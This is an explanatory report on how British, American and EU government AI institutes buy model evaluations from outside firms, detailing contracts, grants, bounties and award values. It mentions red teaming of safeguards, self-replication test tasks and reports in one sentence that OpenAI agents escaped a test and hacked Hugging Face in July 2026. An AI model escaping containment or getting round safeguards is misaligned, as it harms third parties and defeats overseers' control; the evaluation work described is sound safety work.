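# Government contracts, grants and tenders as income for outside AI evaluators

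## What are government AI institutes buying when they pay an outside evaluator?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them. The companies that build models run such tests before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to run their own. These bodies pay companies, non-profits, academics and sometimes individuals to do some of this work, which includes writing test questions, attacking models, finding experimental subjects and building software. An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from both the AI developer and the government, that builds or runs tests of AI models. METR and Apollo Research are two of the better known.

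The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office all use outside evaluators. The three bodies differ a good deal in what they can legally demand from developers and in how much money and staff they have.

### The three bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no legal identity of its own, so DSIT signs its contracts. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

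AISI tests leading models before their release, but only with the developers' agreement. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers get no information about how companies train the top models. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

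CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's responsibilities, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to pre-release testing, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security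 Testing*. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies as a weakness.

The New York Times puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million, while IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operational budget at $15 million. Britain's AISI has £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, which is six to nine times as much.

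The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It is the only one of the three that can compel a developer to submit to testing. Under *Article 92* of the Act, it may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

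The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission may request. It may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. So far the AI Office has preferred technical dialogue, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office's first formal step, on 24 August, was a round of information requests, which Mätzler analyses in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

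The Commission has few staff to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's total of 145 people in six teams, including 38 in the safety team. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

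### What an outside evaluator supplies

An institute that wants to know whether an AI model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen first needs a risk model. This is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and at which steps an AI system would make a difference. Risk models are a product in their own right. The AI Office's tender, worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, includes workshops to produce them.

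The institute uses the risk model to decide which abilities to test, then buys the test material. This may be a set of questions with marked answers or a set of tasks that the model has to carry out on a computer. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for computer tasks, such as one that tests whether a model can copy itself across the internet. These tasks need a scaffold, which is the set of tools, prompts and error handling that lets a language model act as an agent. A weak scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds in the same notice.

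Institutes also need human baselines, the results of people with known skills on the same tasks, because scores mean little without a comparison. For example, AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours for the same attack, which helps readers judge how capable the models are. An expert also has to read and grade open-ended answers, and for laboratory biology this means a biologist with bench experience.

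Red teaming means attacking a model as a hostile user would, to try to break its safeguards. AISI has its own red team, which needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, but outside firms sell the same service. An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task, compared with people who don't have it. It needs dozens or hundreds of participants, and someone has to find, screen and pay them and supervise the sessions. Recruitment requires no knowledge of AI, and an institute can buy it separately.

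Some of these goods are much easier to buy than others. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that a supplier can write a "model neutral" test without access to the model it will be run on. Question sets are often of this kind, but red teaming requires access because the attacker adapts each attempt to the model's last response. If the model is unreleased, the institute must either share its own access or persuade the developer to admit another party. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that building a test and interpreting it are not clearly separate tasks. An institute that buys a finished question set but knows little about how the supplier wrote and checked it may not be able to tell what a score of 70% means.

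### Why a body with its own scientists buys from outside

Most obviously, institutes are buying scarce expertise. An institute that tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks needs virologists, chemists and penetration testers, but it needs many of them for only a few weeks at a time. Employing them all would make little sense and would be hard to afford. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

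Government institutes are also buying speed. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, the capable developer who can build one fastest should do so. Often that will be a firm with a half-finished product. Public agencies are cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build capacity in new fields, while start-ups can try methods that may fail.

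Government institutes also face limits on headcount. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, including cyber, chemical and biological, and agent security, and none was hiring as of 30 September 2026. Employment there also requires US citizenship. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The AI Office cannot create posts without a budget vote. An institute with limited headcount can still sign a service contract if it has the money. That staffing limits lead institutes to buy outside work is an inference from these facts, and no official quoted here makes that link.

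The need for security clearance can be a reason either to hire an outside evaluator or to keep the work in government. Some tests draw on classified material, for instance about pathogens that others have engineered. An institute may then want a supplier whose staff already hold clearances, or may bring in individual experts to work with its own staff. But Thurnherr and colleagues note that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, for the most sensitive material, impossible. They add that people overestimate how much of this work there is, because much biological testing concerns things like troubleshooting a laboratory method, which requires no clearance.

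Joint work with contractors takes coordination, and independent work under a grant gives the institute less control over quality. Thurnherr and colleagues still favour a mix of in-house and outside work, partly because work done wholly inside government does not help build a field of evaluators who can check one another's results.

### How the money moves

A contract is an agreement under which a government buys a specified service or product. A grant is conditional funding towards the costs of a recipient's own project.

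In a tender, a public buyer advertises a contract and suppliers bid for it. The buyer may divide a large tender into lots and award each one separately, so that a biology firm need not also bid for the cyber work. The AI Office's tender had six lots. UK public buyers can also use a dynamic purchasing system, which is a list of pre-approved suppliers that new suppliers can apply to join. The buyer runs a quick competition among suppliers on the list, and the resulting contract is known as a call-off. A direct award goes to one named supplier without competition. A supplier that wins a contract may pay another organisation to do part of the work under a subcontract. The subcontractor then earns public money without dealing with the government, and may not be named in the award notice.

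A bounty is a public offer to pay for work that meets published criteria. Applicants to AISI's 2024 bounty first submitted a design, and those whose designs passed received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test. AISI paid in full only if it accepted the finished work. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, for a total of £3,000 (30 hours at the lower rate) to £15,000 (75 hours at the higher rate) per successful task.

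The table below gives the usual pattern for each route. Individual agreements depart from it, above all on ownership.

| Route | Who sets the task | Who owns the result | When payment comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award | The institute, often after talks with the supplier | The institute, or the supplier with a licence to the institute | On delivery or at agreed milestones |
| Call-off from a dynamic purchasing system | The institute, in a short brief to listed suppliers | As for a direct award | On delivery or at agreed milestones |
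| Open tender in lots | The institute, in a specification for each lot | As for a direct award | At milestones over a longer term |
| Grant | The recipient, within the funder's theme | Usually the recipient | In instalments, towards costs |
| Bounty | The institute sets topics and criteria; the entrant proposes a design | Depends on the bounty's terms; AISI would buy or license scaffolds | Mostly after acceptance |
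| Subcontract | The main contractor, within its own contract | Usually passes up to the main contractor or the institute | When the main contractor pays |

The AI Office can also use Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. An outside evaluator could therefore examine a model to which the developer must provide access. Under the July regulation, the Commission can choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list produced by such a call, or through ordinary procurement. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, 60 independent experts recruited to advise on the Act.

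An invented example shows how a contract differs from a grant. An institute contracts a small biology lab to write 200 multiple-choice questions on why laboratory procedures fail. The contract sets the format, the topics and a price of £60,000, or £300 a question, and requires a second biologist to check every answer. The institute rejects 20 of the questions and pays once the lab has replaced them. Because the price is fixed, the lab makes £10,000 if the work costs it £50,000 and loses £10,000 if the work costs £70,000. The institute owns the questions and can keep them secret so that no developer trains a model on them.

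Suppose the same lab instead applies for a £60,000 grant to study how well models diagnose failed procedures, and plans to produce 200 questions. The funder covers wages and other costs every quarter. Halfway through, the lab discovers that multiple choice is too easy for current models, so with the funder's consent it writes 120 multiple-choice questions and 80 open-ended ones that a biologist must mark. The lab owns the questions and can use them in later work. But if it spends only £50,000, the funder keeps the other £10,000, so the lab has no surplus to support it until the next project. Under the terms of AISI's bounty, the lab would have taken more risk than under either arrangement, because it would have had to write the questions before knowing whether anyone would pay for them.

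Many agreements between governments and evaluators involve no payment. The main American form is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and a partner share work but the laboratory pays the partner no money. NIST has announced one between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, and also runs a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. A partner may gain access to government scientists, a say in how the field measures things, and a credential that impresses other funders. It still has to pay the people it assigns to the work from other funds.

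The AI Office is developing a system with a similar effect, which would score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Nineteen organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A high score could bring evaluators paid work from developers, though no public money. Developers have to assess the systemic risks of their most capable models, and the office regards external evaluators as a key part of that assessment.

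## What has the UK AI Security Institute bought by contract?

Since January 2024, DSIT has published at least 27 awards for AISI's evaluation work, worth about £24 million in total. That is a little over a third of the institute's current annual funding. About £13 million went to organisations that build tests, run them or study risks. The rest went to Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, and to two firms that administered spending for AISI.

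DSIT posts its awards on two government websites. Find a Tender covers contracts above a legal value threshold, while Contracts Finder also covers smaller ones. Many contracts appear on both sites, sometimes with different values.

### The direct awards of early 2024

The government launched AISI in November 2023. Between January and March 2024, DSIT bought the institute's first outside work without competition, through at least nine direct awards with a final value of £2.1 million. Seven of the nine suppliers were American. Before these awards, DSIT was buying cyber research in short instalments. For example, the full title of its *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) ends with "Phase 1B, Month 2-3".

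Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, did research for the institute, but its task is described only by the title of DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). Under DSIT's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024), Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, was to write benchmarks, which are tests that a computer can run and mark, and to identify "red line knowledge", presumably information too dangerous for a model to give out. Signature Science of Texas did the same for chemistry. FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory, supplied "tool-enabled" biology tests, in which the model can use software as a scientist would (DSIT, 2024).

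Other suppliers worked on cyber risks and safeguards. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, tested models' safeguards under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). DSIT (2024) hired Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up, to measure models' safeguards and hacking ability. Pattern Labs had a similar contract that also covered advisory work, DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, provided human experts for red teaming under DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). DSIT (2024) also hired Prolific to find participants for an uplift study.

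| Supplier | Work | Dates in 2024 | First value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Safeguards | Signed 1 January | £255,600 | £255,600 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Research and analysis | 15 January – 8 April | £267,618 | £392,487 |
| Signature Science | Chemistry benchmarks | 15 January – 10 April | £137,900 | £148,897 |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | Biology benchmarks | 16 January – 15 March | £289,800 | £289,800 |
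| Prolific | Study participants | 24 January – 11 March | £220,000 | £220,000 |
| Gray Swan | Safeguards and cyber | 29 January – 25 March | £128,770 | £128,770 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber, safeguards, advice | 1 February – 25 April | £195,434 | £293,151 |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests with tools | 5 February – 1 April | £235,084 | £235,084 |
| Turing Innovations | Expert red teaming | Signed 12 March | Below the Find a Tender threshold | £160,750 |

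Most of these contracts initially ran for about eight weeks. For example, Ginkgo's was for two months (DSIT, 2024) and FutureHouse's was for eight weeks (DSIT, 2024).

DSIT relied on Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 to avoid a competition. This lets a public buyer go straight to one supplier when "competition is absent for technical reasons", but only if no reasonable alternative exists and the buyer has not narrowed its requirements to shut competitors out. A typical case would be a spare part that fits only one maker's machine.

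In seven of its notices, DSIT used the same sentence, changing only the supplier's name, to say that the services "can only be supplied by" that firm "owing to technical reasons". It did not say what those reasons were.

Later competitions cast doubt on this explanation, at least for biology. In January 2024, DSIT treated Ginkgo as the only possible supplier of biology benchmarks. By July it had received four bids to build chemistry and biology benchmarks, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). But the two jobs were not identical, and some bidders may have learned the work in between.

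Speed seems a more likely reason for the direct awards. In August 2024, DSIT advertised an open competition for more chemistry and biology tests, and it signed the contract six months later. That is about three times the planned length of most of the early contracts. The regulations have a separate ground for urgency, but it applies only when the urgency comes from events the buyer could not have foreseen, and DSIT did not cite it.

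Gryphon's contract is listed at two values because DSIT extended it. The original price was $334,523 (£267,618) for work up to 11 March. DSIT (2024) then added four weeks and $167,262, which brought the total to £392,487. DSIT (2024) also raised Pattern Labs' price from £195,434 to £293,151. Both increases were half the original price, measured in dollars for Gryphon. The regulations allowed a buyer to add at most half for extra services from an existing contractor without a new competition, so DSIT appears to have added the maximum.

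DSIT also published two contracts on Find a Tender after extensions raised their value above its threshold. It first hired Signature Science for £137,900 and posted the award only on Contracts Finder (DSIT, 2024). An extension then raised the price to £148,897, so DSIT published a second notice on Find a Tender, *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (DSIT, 2024). It did the same for its contract with Turing Innovations.

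### The move to competition

By May 2024, DSIT was inviting bids for AISI's evaluation work. The 17 contracts awarded by competition after that account for about 90% of the £24 million. Their median value was £590,500, compared with £235,000 for the direct awards of early 2024.

Most of the competitions used a dynamic purchasing system. For several, DSIT used the list of AI suppliers (reference RM6200) kept by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing agency. DSIT does not have to advertise these competitions publicly, because it invites the suppliers on the list.

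The Find a Tender notices are easy to misread because DSIT files call-offs under the heading "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", which it also uses for direct awards. Readers have to check the number of bids to tell a contract with 18 bidders from a contract with one.

The table lists the main competed contracts in order of signing date, or start date where DSIT gave no signing date. A dash means DSIT left the detail out of its award notice.

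| Date | Supplier | Work | Value | Length | Route | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gray Swan | Cyber tests, agent safeguards | £440,000 | 4 months | Purchasing system | – |
| July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | – | Purchasing system | 4 |
| August 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Laboratory uplift study | £210,281 | – | Purchasing system | 2 |
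| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | Safeguards research | £459,875 | Up to 9 months | Purchasing system | – |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber misuse tests | £459,000 | 9 months | Purchasing system | – |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for evaluations | £2,300,000 | 5 months | Purchasing system | – |
| November 2024 | Faculty | Survey of safeguards | £298,630 | 5 months | Purchasing system | – |
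| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Hacking challenges | £545,000 | 10 months | Purchasing system | – |
| December 2024 | Capgemini | Help with contracting evaluators | £1,875,000 | 3 months | Purchasing system | – |
| January 2025 | Hack The Box | Simulated infrastructure network | £590,500 | 6 months | Purchasing system | – |
| January 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £1,000,000, later £1,400,000 | 12 months | Restricted procedure | – |
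| February 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | 12 months, plus optional 6 | Open procedure | 3 |
| March 2025 | SpecOps | Simulated company network | £999,600 | 7 weeks | Purchasing system | – |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and tests | £5,000,000 | – | Purchasing system | 18 |
| August 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £5,000,000 | – | Purchasing system | 2 |
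| January 2026 | RAND Europe | AI risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | 6 months | Purchasing system | – |

Three suppliers from early 2024 later won larger contracts in competition. Gray Swan went from £128,770 to £440,000, Pattern Labs from £293,151 to two contracts totalling £918,875, and Prolific from £220,000 to more than £6 million. The early awards may have given these suppliers an advantage, since they had already worked with AISI's staff and knew what the institute wanted, but they may also have been the best bidders.

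### Biology and chemistry

The £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests went to Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). Deloitte had to write questions or tasks, draw up marking schemes, supply experts to take the tests and to grade the answers, and support AISI's uplift studies. DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract 9% of the work, or about £85,500, for laboratory studies.

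DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) was one of the few AISI contracts that any company could find and bid for without first joining a list. Bidding was open from 13 August to 13 September. Only three companies bid, compared with four for Deloitte's £400,000 contract the month before this one was advertised.

AISI bought a laboratory uplift study under a separate contract, DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, was to run a randomised controlled trial. People with different amounts of biology training would carry out a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading language model or a human expert. This design shows whether a model is more useful than a search engine and whether it comes close to a human expert. The contract cost £210,281 and attracted two bids.

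### Cyber tests and safeguards

Several suppliers built hacking tests. DSIT (2024) hired Gray Swan to create capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises ranged from tests of a single skill to tasks with several steps. Gray Swan also had to measure how easily attackers could get AI agents to ignore their safeguards. DSIT (2025) later paid Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, £545,000 for more capture-the-flag tests.

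AISI then moved on to cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of whole computer networks. DSIT (2025) bought one that resembled critical national infrastructure from Hack The Box, a cyber training company. DSIT (2025) bought another, modelled on a company's network, from SpecOps of Seattle. The two specifications were almost the same. Each supplier had to deliver:

- a simulated network that works with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations
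- tasks for a model to attempt in the network
- a worked solution to each task, to prove that it is possible
- a program that marks the model's attempt
- human baselines and an estimate of the expertise each task requires.

Suppliers were not allowed to test the tasks on any model with logging, which reduces the risk of the model's developer seeing them. Hack The Box's contract was worth £590,500 over six months, and SpecOps's was worth £999,600 over seven weeks. DSIT did not publish enough about the size of the two networks to show whether SpecOps charged more for similar work or had more to build.

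DSIT also bought a series of cyber uplift studies for £692,955 (DSIT, 2025). The studies ran from January to October 2025 and measured how much AI helps attackers of different skill levels.

Pattern Labs won two contracts that both ran from 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025 but had separate reference numbers and different tasks. One, for £459,875, paid for research on safeguards, including reports on new attacks and defences, code, and collections of requests that models should refuse (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs' researchers met an AISI researcher every week. The other, for £459,000, covered tests of whether AI makes serious cyber attacks easier to carry out (Contracts Finder, 2024). A copy of the notice on the tender site BidStats, DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024), lists Pattern Labs as the supplier.

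DSIT paid Faculty, a London AI company, £298,630 to survey the defences of selected commercial AI systems and the ways attackers might get round them (DSIT, 2024). AISI's safeguards team used the results in its own risk models.

### The two £5 million contracts

On 1 July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK won the largest contract for evaluation work. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) covers research and tests on hacking and on what models can do without human help. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT first estimated the value at £2.5 million, then doubled it without giving a reason.

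DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value (wider benefits such as jobs or training). Public buyers often give the cheapest bid full marks for price and reduce the others in proportion. If DSIT did so here, a bid at twice the lowest price would have scored 10 out of 20 for price, and could have made up the difference with 10 extra marks out of 70 for quality.

DSIT signed a £5 million contract with Prolific on 21 August (DSIT, 2025). Prolific finds and pays study participants and provides a platform for contacting them, but the contract does not cover tests. AISI planned about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people working for four hours each. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants and lasting 10 to 90 minutes.

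The uplift studies come to about 16,000 hours of participants' time. The other studies would add 3,300 to 60,000 hours if each had 1,000 participants. If AISI spent the full £5 million, it would pay £66 to £259 per hour, which is a lot for online research. It may need participants with scarce skills, or be planning some very large studies (DSIT allowed for up to 25,000 people in one). The £5 million may also be a maximum that AISI does not expect to spend.

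In January, DSIT signed a £1 million contract with Prolific for work for AISI (DSIT, 2025). Four months later, it raised the contract to £1.4 million. DSIT explained in *Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025) that AISI could not move technical studies to another supplier halfway through. A recruitment supplier becomes hard to replace once a study has begun, even if many companies could provide the service.

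### Plans for a supplier list and the awards of 2026

AISI considered setting up its own list of suppliers. In January 2025, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated the list's value at £19.5 million over three years. The list would have covered chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red teaming, criminal misuse, persuasion and deception, autonomous systems, effects on society, and the supply of survey participants. DSIT expected to open the competition in May 2025 but warned suppliers that the competition might not go ahead. It still used the Crown Commercial Service's list when it signed the two £5 million contracts that summer.

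The institute also tried to meet more suppliers in person. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) invited firms that develop evaluations, run studies with human participants, build cyber ranges or get better performance out of models. The institute chose attendees for their expertise, but attending did not put a firm on any approved list.

DSIT was still making direct awards in October 2025, when it paid SaferAI, a French non-profit, £63,543 to review AISI's own methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). It again gave "absence of competition for technical reasons" as its ground. The contract is unusual because the evaluator examines the government body that pays it.

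RAND Europe, a research institute in Cambridge, began work for AISI in January 2026. DSIT paid it £348,959 to develop ways to spot and monitor risks from AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). The work is more research for government departments and regulators than model testing.

Later in 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short contract to continue providing security and programme support to AISI (DSIT, 2026). DSIT announced its plan on 16 June, six days before publishing the award. In early 2024, it had published some direct awards after the work began. A DSIT notice copied on the tender site Stotles describes another planned direct award, to Revelio Labs for labour market data. Neither purchase is income for an evaluator.

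### The evaluation fund and the bounty

In October 2024, AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of its evaluations by buying them from outside. DSIT gave Smarter Society, a small London company, a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for this purpose (DSIT, 2025). The fund also related to AISI's research on how models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals. The contract ran until 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year.

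Capgemini, a large consultancy, received £1.875 million for a related contract that ended on the same day. AISI was hiring a series of partners to develop evaluations, and the contract was for a "Strategic Business Partner" to support this "with an emphasis on flexibility and pace" (DSIT, 2025).

DSIT did not separate the administrators' fees from any money they passed on. £2.3 million would be a very high fee for five months of administration, so Smarter Society probably paid most of the money to the people who wrote the evaluations. Capgemini may also have passed money on, but this is less clear from the description of its contract.

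In the same months, AISI ran its bounty for tests of what AI agents can do on their own. It announced the scheme in November 2024 in *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty*. After more people than expected showed interest, AISI moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December. A member of its technical staff reviewed each design, and applicants were to hear by 19 January. They then had to finish by 15 March at the latest, with feedback from AISI as they worked.

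A £3,000 payment would cover 15 to 30 hours of development at the bounty's rates of £100 to £200 an hour, and a £15,000 payment would cover 75 to 150 hours. That is between two days and four weeks of full-time work. AISI said it would pay more for exceptionally good tasks that took a lot of effort.

The fund may have paid for the bounty. The dates and purpose match, but neither DSIT's notice nor AISI's announcement connects the two. At £5,000 to £17,000 per successful task, including £2,000 for computing, the full £2.3 million would have paid for between 135 and 460 tasks.

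### How much reached evaluators

The 27 awards divide roughly as follows, at their latest published values.

| Recipients | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and risk researchers | £13.4 million | 55% |
| Participant recruitment (Prolific) | £6.6 million | 27% |
| Administrators (Smarter Society and Capgemini) | £4.2 million | 17% |

If the administrators had passed on everything they received, evaluators' income would rise to £17.5 million. Prolific also pays some of its money to participants.

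Rethink Priorities and its UK arm hold contracts worth £5.5 million, about 40% of the evaluators' £13.4 million share. Deloitte has £1.35 million and Pattern Labs £1.2 million. Eight suppliers, including Ginkgo, FutureHouse and Trail of Bits, received less than £300,000 each.

AISI also buys many things that have nothing to do with outside evaluation, so the total of DSIT's purchases for AISI would overstate evaluators' income. AISI hired the law firm Dentons for £1 million, as Local Government Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appoints law firm to £1m contract* reports. It set aside £720,000 for an organisation to employ the writers and editors of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. It has paid for security tests of its own computers under DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*.

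### What the notices leave out

The values in award notices are what DSIT agreed to spend, and actual payments may be lower. Some notices also give a range that extends far above the award. The range goes up to £5.3 million for Smarter Society's £2.3 million award and up to £4.5 million for Capgemini's £1.875 million award. Counting the top of each range instead of the award would more than double the two firms' apparent income. To find out what AISI actually paid, a researcher would have to check DSIT's separate records of payments over £25,000.

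Most subcontractors have not been named publicly. DSIT gave the share of Deloitte's £950,000 contract that would go to laboratories but did not name the laboratories. The award notice also omits the people and firms who supplied evaluations through Smarter Society's fund.

DSIT also publishes some awards late. It signed Smarter Society's contract in October 2024 and published it in October 2025, six months after the work ended. Rethink Priorities' £545,000 contract took ten months to appear, and SpecOps' award appeared eight weeks after the contract finished. Anyone who counted AISI's contracts in September 2025 would have missed at least £2.8 million. Some awards from 2026 may be missing now for the same reason.

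Careless entries make other contracts hard to find. On Find a Tender, the FutureHouse and Prolific contracts have their prices as titles ("235084" and "5000000"), and SaferAI's is titled "Justification". DSIT classified Rethink Priorities' hacking challenges as a "Surveillance system" and several of the research contracts of early 2024 as "Works", the category for construction. It also dated the award of Gray Swan's £440,000 contract two months after the work started and 20 days after the notice.

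Duplicate notices can lead to a contract being counted twice. On 13 November 2024, DSIT (2024) published a notice of Faculty's award with a range of up to £600,000, then replaced it the same day with one with a range of up to £900,000. Both notices are still online and are for the same £298,630.

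## What do the UK institute's grants pay for?

AISI also gives grants through three programmes. Their combined budget is about £36 million, more than the £24 million of contracts, but little of it seems to pay for testing models. Most known recipients are university researchers. Companies, charities and other governments provide part of the money.

| Programme | Budget | Each grant | Who could apply | Applications | Awards |
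|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million (first phase) | Up to £200,000 | UK universities, businesses and non-profits, with foreign partners | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 | Universities, research bodies and non-profits in any country | Over 100 in the first three months | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Usually £50,000–£1 million | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Over 800 | 60 |

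### Systemic AI Safety Grants

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, the first grant programme from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), pay for research on protecting society as AI spreads into places like hospitals, courts and banks. AISI's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, contrasts this with "model safety", which includes testing models for harmful capabilities. AISI already did that testing and wanted the grants to fund other work.

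The government set aside £8.5 million for the programme, including £4 million for about 20 projects in a first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to use the first projects to find promising directions for larger grants in a second phase. By mid-2025, AISI's *Grants* page listed the programme as closed and did not mention a second phase. That summer, AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to try the Alignment Project.

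Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications for the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Systemic Safety Grants. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the recipients and their project titles. A university is listed first on 17 of the projects. The organisations listed first on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator), and Newton's Tree, a company that helps hospitals use AI.

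None of the recipients is a company that specialises in testing AI models. Three of the projects have titles that clearly involve tests:

- A University of Oxford team proposed evaluations and a form of certification for AI agents that operate a computer.
- Researchers at Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology set out to assess how far models that interpret images threaten privacy by working out where a photograph was taken. They also planned to look for ways to reduce the risk.
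- Yali Du of King's College London proposed to evaluate how well groups of AI agents cooperate.

These university teams count as outside evaluators, though testing is a small part of what their universities do. Two more projects may involve tests. One at Edinburgh studies AI agents in competitive and cooperative games, and one at Leeds studies agents in telecoms networks. At £200,000 each, the three clear cases would have received at most £600,000, and all five at most £1 million. DSIT paid SpecOps almost as much for one simulated company network.

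Most of the other projects have little to do with model testing. For example, the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, and an Oxford project is about how AI systems should make hard choices. AISI expected the 20 projects to produce results over the following 12 months.

Two of the recipients also sell testing to AISI through subsidiaries, but their grants pay for other research. The Alan Turing Institute's subsidiary provided experts for red teaming under contract, while the institute's grant is for research on disinformation during security incidents. Imperial College London's company won the contract for the laboratory uplift study, and the college's grant is for a secure way of running AI models.

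### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund looks more promising for evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the fund is meant to help develop "the next generation of AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations". AISI told applicants that it might use their research in its own tests of models. The fund covers research on attempts to get round models' safeguards, the misuse of AI, and failures in critical systems such as energy grids.

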